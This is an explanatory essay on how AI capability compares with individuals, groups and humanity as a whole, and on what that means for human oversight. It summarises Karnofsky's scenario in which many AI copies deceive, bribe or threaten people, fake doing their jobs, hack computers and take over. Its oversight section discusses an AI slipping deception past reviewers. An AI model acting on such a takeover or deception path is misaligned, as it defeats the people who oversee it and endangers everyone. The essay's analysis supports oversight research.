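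Voting has a similar weakness. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how accurate a majority is when people answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each of *n* people (an odd number) is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed over every *i* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*.

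| Each voter's accuracy | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Voting makes a group much more accurate than its members if they are usually right, and much less accurate if they are usually wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be the most popular. If 30% of people know the answer and the rest split evenly among seven wrong answers, a large crowd will almost certainly choose correctly.

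But people often make the same mistake. Many think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, because it is the state's best-known city (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose a quarter of the questions on a test are misleading in this way, and each person has a 30% chance of answering those correctly and a 70% chance on the others. Individuals average 60%, as in the top row of the table, but even a very large crowd will get only 75%, because it will miss every misleading question.

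Averages of numerical estimates have a limit too. If people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the typical error of an average of *k* estimates, as a fraction of one person's error, is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

If people's errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten people's estimates cuts the typical error to 32% of an individual's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging ten estimates cuts it only to 57%, and no number of people can get it below 50%.

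Even when members' errors are independent, a majority vote can be less accurate than the group's best member. If one of five people is right 90% of the time and the other four 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The group would do better to let the best person decide, if it knew who that was.

### Experiments with small groups

In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles, such as getting people across a river under awkward rules, to individuals and to groups of four. On the first three puzzles, the groups found the answer in 8 of 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of 63. Some of this gap is expected because a group of four has four chances to include someone who can solve the puzzle, as Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out in 1955. If we treat the three puzzles as equally hard, the coverage formula predicts that groups of four would succeed 28% of the time even if their members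 didn't help each other. Shaw's groups succeeded 53% of the time, but only five groups took part, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Shaw also recorded how the groups worked. According to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), most of the suggestions that groups rejected on the last two problems, which nobody solved, were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. People seem to be better at spotting each other's mistakes than their own, a benefit of groups that the coverage formula leaves out.

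In 1952, Donald Taylor and William Faust compared individuals, pairs and groups of four at the game of Twenty Questions. Both kinds of group needed fewer questions than individuals to identify an object. Groups of four failed less often than pairs but needed about as many questions when they succeeded. Individuals spent the fewest person-minutes per solution.

Both studies compared groups with individuals in general. In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues compared groups with the best individual, which is a harder standard to beat. They gave 760 students a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. The students worked it out by proposing sums and seeing the answers in code. Groups of three, four and five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two. Groups of five did no better than groups of three.

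This puzzle suits groups because members can combine partial deductions and show each other why an answer is right. Other tasks give different results.

| Kind of task | Usual result against the best member | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work that divides into specialised parts | The group wins, often by a lot | Designing an airliner |
| Estimates from people of similar ability | The group often wins | Guessing a weight |
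| Puzzles with answers that are obvious once seen | The group ties, or wins if members combine ideas | Shaw's river crossings |
| Questions on which the expert can't prove she is right | The group often loses | A vote in which one person knows the answer |
| Work that needs a single design | The group often ties or loses | Making a crossword |

The crossword example comes from a 1938 study by Robert Thorndike, which AI Impacts also summarises. Groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

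Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but most chose someone else when the researchers spread his good points among the members, so that each saw only a few. Together the members still had all the facts they needed, but they mainly discussed the ones everybody already knew.

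### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether some groups, like some people, are better than others at almost everything. They first tested 40 groups of three people on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation. It also predicted how well a group later played checkers against a computer (correlation 0.52). A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results.

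Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the intelligence of the group's best member (0.19) and with its members' average intelligence (0.15). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

These results suggest that recruiting one brilliant person may do little for a small team. But they don't show that the teams outperformed their best members, because the correlation could also be weak if teams ignored those members.

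Later researchers have had trouble reproducing *c*. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies had too few groups to detect the relevant correlations reliably. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that they didn't support a general factor. In three further experiments, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta estimated that members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups.

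The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. *High-performing teams* describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but several on tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests. So a group that solves logic puzzles well won't necessarily be good at negotiating a contract.

### Two matches

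In both chess and Go, a very strong player has competed alone against a team. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against the World Team, which more than 50,000 people joined. Each side had about a day per move, and the team chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

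The team played far better than most of its members could have. Anatoly Karpov had easily won a similar game against internet voters in 1996, so the organisers set up a discussion forum and recruited four young players to recommend moves. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the forum's analysis into a single tree of possible moves and replies. Strong grandmasters began sending her their ideas. The team's tenth move had not appeared in any recorded game, and voters followed Krush's recommendation on every move from then until the fiftieth.

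A computer later showed that the game was still theoretically a draw at that point. The team lost it on move 54, when voters again followed Krush, although another adviser had suggested a move that would have held the draw. Judged by coverage, which requires only that someone find the right move, the team would have saved the game.

Kasparov read the team's forum during the game and sometimes consulted two other players. His win shows that one exceptional person, with a little help, could narrowly beat a large and well-organised group. It doesn't show that the team was worse than its own best player, because Kasparov wasn't a member.

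In 2017 five Chinese Go professionals, all world champions, played as a team against AlphaGo. They had two and a half hours plus overtime, discussed their moves, and resigned after 254 moves. In the same week AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in all three games.

The Go team had much less opportunity to improve on its members' play than Kasparov's opponents did. It had an afternoon instead of four months, and its members weren't used to working together. One of them, Chen Yaoye, said team play takes a lot of coordination (Google, 2017). The players treated the game as fun, and Google DeepMind had presented it as a test of how AlphaGo would adapt to their combined style.

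AlphaGo was also so strong that we can learn little from the result about how much the team gained by working together. In games between programs, this version was three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol, meaning that the older version needed three free stones at the start for an even game. Even if working together had made the five professionals a full stone stronger than any of them alone, a large improvement at that level, they would still have lost.

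### Pooled forecasts

Forecasting shows more clearly how AI compares with both individuals and crowds, because researchers can score all of them on the same questions. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested AI models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The best models appeared to beat the site's human crowd but were well behind a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The order was the same in late 2025 on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the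 future* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

The superforecasters' figure comes from the median of their forecasts. A reader commenting on the announcement objected that this compared one AI with a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. An AI could therefore be better than most individual superforecasters and still appear to trail "superforecasters".

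By July 2026 the best AI systems had also caught up with the crowd. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so this was closer to a comparison between two groups.

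The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison relies on a two-year-old baseline instead of having both sides forecast at the same time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

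Metaculus avoids this difficulty by having ten professional forecasters and many AI programs, or bots, answer the same new questions at the same time. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. When Metaculus pooled the forecasts on each side, the professionals led the best ten bots by only 1.25 points per question, too small a lead to rule out chance. The top bot alone was 4.51 points behind the professional team, while pools of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind.

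The gap was even smaller in the next round, when the professional team led by 0.26 points and only four of the ten professionals beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But a pool of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. Adding weak forecasters to a strong group made it worse, as the voting example with one expert and four weaker members suggests.

AI has also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major Metaculus tournament in August, though de Neufville works with a company that makes one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well it does on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

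On ForecastBench, AI went from trailing the superforecaster crowd to roughly matching it in less than a year. In forecasting, at least, AI did not take long to close the gap between a very good individual and a small group of such people.

### Pooled diagnoses

Pooling doctors' diagnoses can make them much more accurate. In 2019 Michael Barnett and colleagues published a study of doctors and medical students who had diagnosed written cases on an online platform. Each listed the most likely diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if the right one was in the top three. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for combined lists from nine people. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

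Those figures compare groups with the average individual. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues compared groups of doctors with the best doctor in each group, using more than 20,000 judgements by 140 doctors about mammograms and photographs of skin. Pooling a group's judgements beat its best doctor when the members were about equally accurate, but the best doctor did better alone when their accuracy differed too much.

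In 2025 Nikolas Zöller and colleagues tested doctors, AI models and mixtures of both on 2,133 written cases. A pool of five AI models outperformed 85% of the individual doctors on average. Mixed pools of doctors and models did better than doctors alone or models alone, because doctors often knew the right diagnosis when the models didn't. So a system can beat most individual doctors and still benefit from what doctors know. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so doctors may have less to add to current ones.

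### Are companies already superhuman?

Some writers argue that companies and states are superhuman intelligences that have existed for centuries. Kuipers (2012) describes corporations as intelligent artificial agents that already share the world with us. AI Impacts suggests studying organisations as cases where people create something that outperforms any individual and then try to control it. A constitution, for instance, is its writers' attempt to control a state that will be far more powerful than they are.

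AI Impacts gives examples of groups outperforming individuals in several ways. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but they don't necessarily treat any patient better. A hospital can treat more illnesses than any one of its doctors can. Making a pencil takes loggers, miners and chemists, and no one person has all their skills.

Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that combine many smaller minds and are much more powerful than any existing group, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. Today's corporations come close to this but don't meet his definition.

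Another objection is that organisations are less versatile than people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* attributes this view to Luke Muehlhauser, who formerly ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The objection is stronger for a small firm with one product than for a state, which can hire people with almost any skill.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that companies make mistakes outsiders can see. Human advice could often improve their decisions, so they are not efficient relative to humans. A comment on AI Impacts' article makes the same argument and suggests a test. If companies always found the best way to achieve their goals, anyone could get the best nuclear power station people can imagine by writing a company the right contract. Few buyers would trust a contract to do that. Most companies don't even run internal prediction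 markets, where employees could bet on whether a project will succeed.

A reply under the same article accepts that no company is efficient relative to the best human institutions, such as markets, which draw on many more people. But it argues that efficiency is always relative to somebody, and that an institution may become efficient relative to the person or small group trying to control it. The article and the reply can both be right, because they compare companies with different people. For example, American tobacco companies won almost every lawsuit by individual smokers for about four decades, but in 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion.

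## One AI or many: matching cost, time and numbers

A company can copy an AI model in minutes and run as many copies as its computers allow, so the AI side of a comparison can be a group too. The comparison might use one answer from the model, the best of a thousand attempts, or the work of thousands of copies that split up the task. A model that loses to people when it gets one attempt may beat them when it gets a thousand.

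### One answer or many attempts

Suppose a programmer can fix 60% of a set of software faults, spending an hour and charging $100 on each. A model fixes 30% on its first try, which takes six minutes and costs $2 per fault. With one try each, the programmer fixes twice as many. But the model could make ten tries in an hour, or fifty for $100. If each try has an independent 30% chance of fixing any given fault, ten tries will fix about 97% of the faults. If instead half the faults are beyond the model and each try has a 60% chance of fixing any of the others, the model can never fix more than half, and the programmer still does better.

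In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues ran a real version of this test in *Large Language Monkeys*, using SWE-bench Lite, a collection of faults from public software projects. An open model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt worked on 56% of them. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt, so the open model was far behind it with one attempt and well ahead with 250. If the faults had been equally hard and the attempts independent, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them, so many of the model's failures did recur.

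The 56% is the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, and it relies on software tests to identify the attempt that worked. On problems with no automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that voting and similar ways of choosing an answer improved little after several hundred attempts.

A fair count of attempts depends on who chooses the final answer. If a model tries a thousand ideas and submits one, it has made one attempt with a lot of effort, like a person who fills a notepad before answering. If it submits a thousand answers and gets credit when any of them matches the answer key, the human score should also count a problem as solved when any of many attempts is correct. In the FrontierMath contest, giving o4-mini eight tries would have matched the number of human teams, but each team had a different set of specialists.

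### Equal money

OpenAI's o3 made two runs on the original ARC puzzles in 2024. It scored 75.7% when it generated six solutions per puzzle, at about $27 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% when it generated 1,024, which took about 170 times as much computing, or roughly $4,600 a puzzle at the same rate. Both scores are well above the average person's on a similar public set. But $4,600 would have paid about 900 people $5 each to try the puzzle, and when about ten people tried each puzzle in the public set, at least one of them solved it 98.8% of the time. For the same money, people would have beaten o3, provided somebody could recognise the right answers. This is no longer true, because leading models now score above 90% for very little money.

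By 2025, AI was often much cheaper than a person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a software engineer earns $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging a program, and that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. One human attempt therefore costs as much as 5 to 100 AI attempts.

The cheaper worker isn't always the faster one. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or word fragments, on tasks of that length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. At that speed, a single copy producing tokens one after another would take 48 minutes to eight hours.

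Prices also change quickly, by amounts that depend on what the buyer wants. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year, while the price adjusted for quality fell by about 52%. The 52% is uncertain, because leaving out tests that models may have seen in training changes it by about two-thirds. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. The cost of a task could stop falling even as that price drops if buyers keep moving to models that reason for longer.

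### Equal time

RE-Bench, which the testing organisation METR published in 2024, compared people and AI agents at several time limits. Its seven problems were AI research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on a chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours.

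The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from extra time. On the human side, the 32 hours were four experts' separate eight-hour attempts, with only the best score counting, so the people were also a small group. An agent's eight hours cost about $120 in tokens, while METR paid an expert about $1,900, so matching the two sides by cost instead of time would have given the agents about fifteen times as many hours as the experts.

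Newer results suggest that AI now leads at longer time limits too. The best model beat the expert baseline in the TasteVal experiments, which allowed each side 40 hours of computing, and an OpenAI system won the open-ended division of the 2026 AtCoder finals. Neither test used a series of time limits, as RE-Bench did, so it's unclear at what time limit, if any, people would now overtake the best model.

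### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

These tests involve a few copies of a model at most. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, considers hundreds of millions of copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes blog, 2022). He argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity as a whole, by which he literally means killing, enslaving or confining everyone.

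He begins with an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 calculations for training and 10^14 a second for each running copy, which gives

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years of work. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

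The copies could then multiply. Each might earn as much as a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader and use the money to rent more computers. Some could also research ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions.

If the copies turned against people, they would first need a place where people couldn't switch them off. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or pretend to still be doing their jobs while using a company's machines for their own plans. From there they could develop weapons, build robots and break into other people's computers until they were strong enough to win. Karnofsky compares them to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who attack us using only the internet.

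Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are hostile and cooperate with each other, and leaves the reasons to other essays. A common reply is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, so no single side could take over. He answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs on every side shared goals that people don't and were willing to work together. That is a large assumption, and without it some of the AIs would be counted as part of the human side.

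Speed could make the copies more dangerous. Six million copies thinking 50 times as fast as a person could do the same 300 million years of work, if the hardware could run them at that speed. Each would do a year's thinking in about a week, leaving people little time to respond.

If Karnofsky is right, the owners of an AI that matches one person could make it outmatch humanity as a whole just by adding more computers, without making it any smarter.

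### How many copies could run now

Epoch AI's research makes it possible to update Karnofsky's figure with real hardware and models.

| Source | What would run | Number of copies or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | A future human-level AI, on the computers that trained it | About 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-5, on OpenAI's chips | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
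| Calculation from Epoch AI, 2026 | A large open model at 35 tokens a second, on Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025 | 14 million to 570 million |
| Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* | The most capable models, on two years' production of chips | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| Stewart, 2026 | Cheap models, on the same future chips | Up to nearly 2 billion |

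For the 2025 estimate, Epoch AI divided the 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 produced each day by the number of tokens needed for one person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day's worth of software tasks, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get 7 million. A third method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

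Much of the range in the third row comes from how much text each copy has to hold in memory. The chips can produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests are short, but only 500 million when each request includes 128,000 tokens of earlier material, as is common in long programming jobs. Memory is the main limit in such cases. Li and Bye base their forecast on expected shipments of memory chips.

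Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. But customers' demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, so few chips are likely to be free to run large numbers of extra agents.

According to *Counting AGIs* (2024), a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. It seems plausible that within a few years there will be enough hardware to run Karnofsky's 300 million copies, but today's agents still don't meet his starting assumption because they can't do everything a remote worker can.

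### Why many copies may add less than many people

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do, partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.8, averaging the estimates of a million copies still leaves 89% of one copy's typical error. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that beats one copy of the Go program KataGo will beat a million, whereas people who trained under different teachers may not all fall for it. Companies can reduce this problem by combining different models, as Cassi AI does in forecasting.

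Some work also has to happen in order. If a share *s* of a job can't be divided, *n* equally fast workers can finish it at most

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one worker. When 5% of the job is indivisible, a thousand copies finish it about 20 times as fast, and a million are hardly any faster. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a report from July 2026 with a similar conclusion about research: limits on parallel work could delay runaway technological growth even with millions of virtual researchers. Faster copies would help with any indivisible part that consists of thinking, but not with waiting for cells to grow.

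Physical work is harder to scale up. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that software can spread almost instantly, while factories have to build each robot. Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit people and operate existing machines remotely. That may be enough to guard a few data centers, but running the world's farms and power stations would take far more.

The number of copies also falls if each needs much more computation to perform well. Hardware that could run 170 million copies of o3 in its lower-compute mode could run only about 1 million in the mode that scored 12 points higher. When AI first matches the best human at most tasks, there may be far fewer copies at that level than the estimates in the table suggest.

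These objections matter most for work that depends on one long chain of reasoning or on slow experiments, and much less for jobs such as finding security holes, where each copy can search a different program and one success may be enough. Karnofsky's scenario relies heavily on breaking into computers, so weak coordination alone wouldn't rule it out.

### Definitions that include scale

Some definitions of very advanced AI specify how much work copies of a system do together, as well as how good each copy is. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that within ten years AI could exceed experts in most fields and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group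 AI Futures Project, used a "superhuman coder" as one of its milestones.

| Definition | Skill of each copy | Number | Speed | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Above expert level in most fields | Enough to match a very large corporation's output | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2024 | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed | The computers used for training |
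| Superhuman coder, 2025 | Able to do any coding task in AI research | 30 times the company's research engineers | 30 times as fast as its best engineer | 5% of the company's computing |

Output is a better test of OpenAI's description than the number of workers alone, because output reflects everything the AIs fail to do. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 7 million workers, more than the 2.1 million at the world's largest employer, but GPT-5 couldn't have run that employer.

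The superhuman coder is the most precise of the three. A company with 100 research engineers would need to run 3,000 agents, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. If the work divided perfectly, they would do as much as 90,000 copies of that engineer. An AI that writes better code than anyone alive wouldn't qualify if it used the company's whole computing budget. *AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast* goes much further, predicting that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computing power.

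The group has since adopted milestones based on what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for reaching this milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

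*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two more demanding milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In November, all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

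The researcher milestone compares one group with another, so AIs could reach it through numbers and speed even if the best human researcher still had better ideas than any single copy. The expert milestone compares AI with the best people in each field. The forecasts for both rely heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so better measurements could change the forecast dates considerably.

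### What a fair match would report

No comparison can make everything equal. If a person and a model each get one attempt, the model's attempt may cost a hundredth as much, so on equal budgets the model may get a hundred attempts. What to hold equal depends on the decision. An employer with a fixed budget should compare them at equal cost, while someone who needs an answer tonight should compare them at equal time.

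A report can still give the same details for both sides:

- **Attempts:** how many each side made, how many it submitted, and who or what chose the final answer.
- **Time:** the hours from start to finish, and the total hours of work if several people or copies worked at once.
- **Cost:** pay for the people and computing for the AI, with the date of the prices and any equipment both sides used.
- **Team size:** how many people or copies took part, whether they could communicate, and whether the copies came from one model or several.

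Scores at several budgets are more useful than a score at one, because the leader can change with the budget. In RE-Bench, AI agents scored four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

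## Which comparison matters for human oversight

People who oversee an AI need to know whether they can judge its work and conduct well enough to correct or stop it in time, whereas an employer choosing between a person and a model needs to know which does the job better for the money. Overseers may be able to do this even if the AI is better at the work than they are. A hospital manager who has never operated on anyone can still oversee surgeons by asking other surgeons to review difficult cases and counting how many patients recover.

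### The argument for humanity as a whole

The argument for comparing AI with humanity as a whole starts from the fact that overseers can get help.

1. To oversee an AI, some person or group has to be able to tell good work from bad and safe conduct from dangerous conduct.
2. The overseer needn't be one person. People can pool their judgements, divide the work among specialists, use tools and spend weeks on a question.
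3. A well-organised group can therefore find faults that any one of its members would miss.
4. So people may still be able to oversee an AI that is better than any individual.
5. Once an AI is better than every possible arrangement of people, adding reviewers, replacing them or giving them more time won't restore direct judgement, in which people assess the work themselves instead of trusting another AI's assessment.
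6. The comparison with humanity as a whole therefore shows whether direct judgement is still possible.

Suppose an AI writes the control software for a water treatment plant, and a reviewer finds 30% of the flaws in it. If reviewers work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, *k* reviewers together find 1 − 0.7^*k* of the flaws. If instead no reviewer can find 20% of the flaws, but each still finds 30% of the total, then each finds 37.5% of the findable flaws, and *k* reviewers together find 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^*k*) of all the flaws.

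| Reviewers | Flaws found if people can find all of them | Flaws found if 20% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 80% |

With one or two reviewers, the two cases look almost the same. But a company that hires ten will catch nearly all the flaws in one case, while in the other it will miss a fifth of them no matter how many more people it hires. The comparison with humanity as a whole measures this limit on what human reviewers can catch together.

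The limit of human oversight is what humanity as a whole could detect, not what one team could. If a company's reviewers are all programmers, they may miss a flaw that a chemist would see at once, but the company can fix that by hiring a chemist. People working together may also find flaws that none of them would find alone. A flaw is therefore beyond human oversight only if no combination of people, however organised, would find it.

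### The overseer is usually one busy person

The person overseeing an AI is often a rater with a few minutes per answer, or an operator watching a screen at the end of a shift. An AI can get bad output past that person long before it could get it past the best team people could assemble, so comparing AI with individuals will predict oversight failures sooner than comparing it with humanity as a whole.

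The law mostly assumes overseers of this kind. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In the example above, a second reviewer raises the share of flaws found from 30% to about half.

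People are often bad at overseeing algorithms. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

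The reply to this objection is that people can change these arrangements. A hospital could make radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's, or send disagreements to a second reader. Whether such changes can work depends on what people can do when well organised, which the comparison with humanity as a whole measures. But that comparison doesn't show whether a hospital's present radiologists are catching the AI's mistakes. To find that out, the hospital has to test those radiologists with their usual workload. The objection therefore seems right about whether a particular system is safe to use today.

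Humanity can examine one piece of work very thoroughly, but it can't examine everything that way. Epoch AI's central estimate was that OpenAI could run enough copies of GPT-5 to do the work of 7 million people. If ten people each spent an hour checking every person-day of that work, it would take almost 9 million full-time reviewers. Checking a random 1% would take about 90,000 reviewers and would reveal common faults, but a single dangerous act would have a 99% chance of being left out of the sample.

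Time is a further limit. Step 2 allows people weeks to think, but an AI that breaks into a power company's network may finish in minutes. Arbital warns that the strategies of a strongly superhuman AI may take effect faster than people can react. The relevant comparison is therefore with whatever people can organise before the harm is done, which may be much less than humanity as a whole.

### Rare failures and weak deceivers

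Most comparisons of ability use average performance, but oversight can fail because of a single case. An AI might be better than any human institution at approving loans and still, once in a million applications, do something that any bank clerk would recognise as absurd. KataGo had a weakness of this kind. It could beat world champions at Go but lost to a well-prepared amateur. An AI can also mislead people who are better at the work than it is. A chatbot that is bad at accounting might still persuade a tired accountant that a false invoice is real.

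Arbital links each level of its scale of AI ability to something the AI's operators should expect, and several of these concerns begin well below the superhuman level.

| The AI compared with its operators | What they should expect |
|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | No surprising tactics |
| Infrahuman | Some surprising tactics, but no surprising results overall |
| Par-human | Any safeguard that depends on beating the AI may fail |
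| High-human | The AI will probably see any strategy they can see |
| Superhuman | They can't foresee everything it might do |
| Efficient | The AI will see every opportunity they can see |
| Strongly superhuman | It may win even from a very bad starting position |

A defender of the argument can accept all of this. The argument is that people lose direct judgement above the threshold, which doesn't imply that they are safe below it. A government that used the threshold as a safety limit would be misapplying the argument.

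People can contribute to oversight when an AI's failures are rare but easy to see. A bank clerk who can spot an absurd loan that the AI approved is useful even if the AI is much better than she is on average. But she has to be shown the loan, and the bank may have stopped paying clerks to review loans because the AI was so rarely wrong.

To account for deception, a useful comparison would include work that the AI has tried to make look better than it is, and would record what the overseers did when they caught it. If reviewers detect 99% of an AI's attempts to deceive them, an AI that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, they are very likely to catch its first attempt, so the 63% matters only if the AI's owners keep running it after that.

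### Checking can be easier than doing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for more than 160 years, but Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by Alpöge and Claude the day after he announced it. If people can check work they couldn't have done, they may be able to oversee an AI that is already better than humanity as a whole at that work, in which case the threshold in step 5 is too low.

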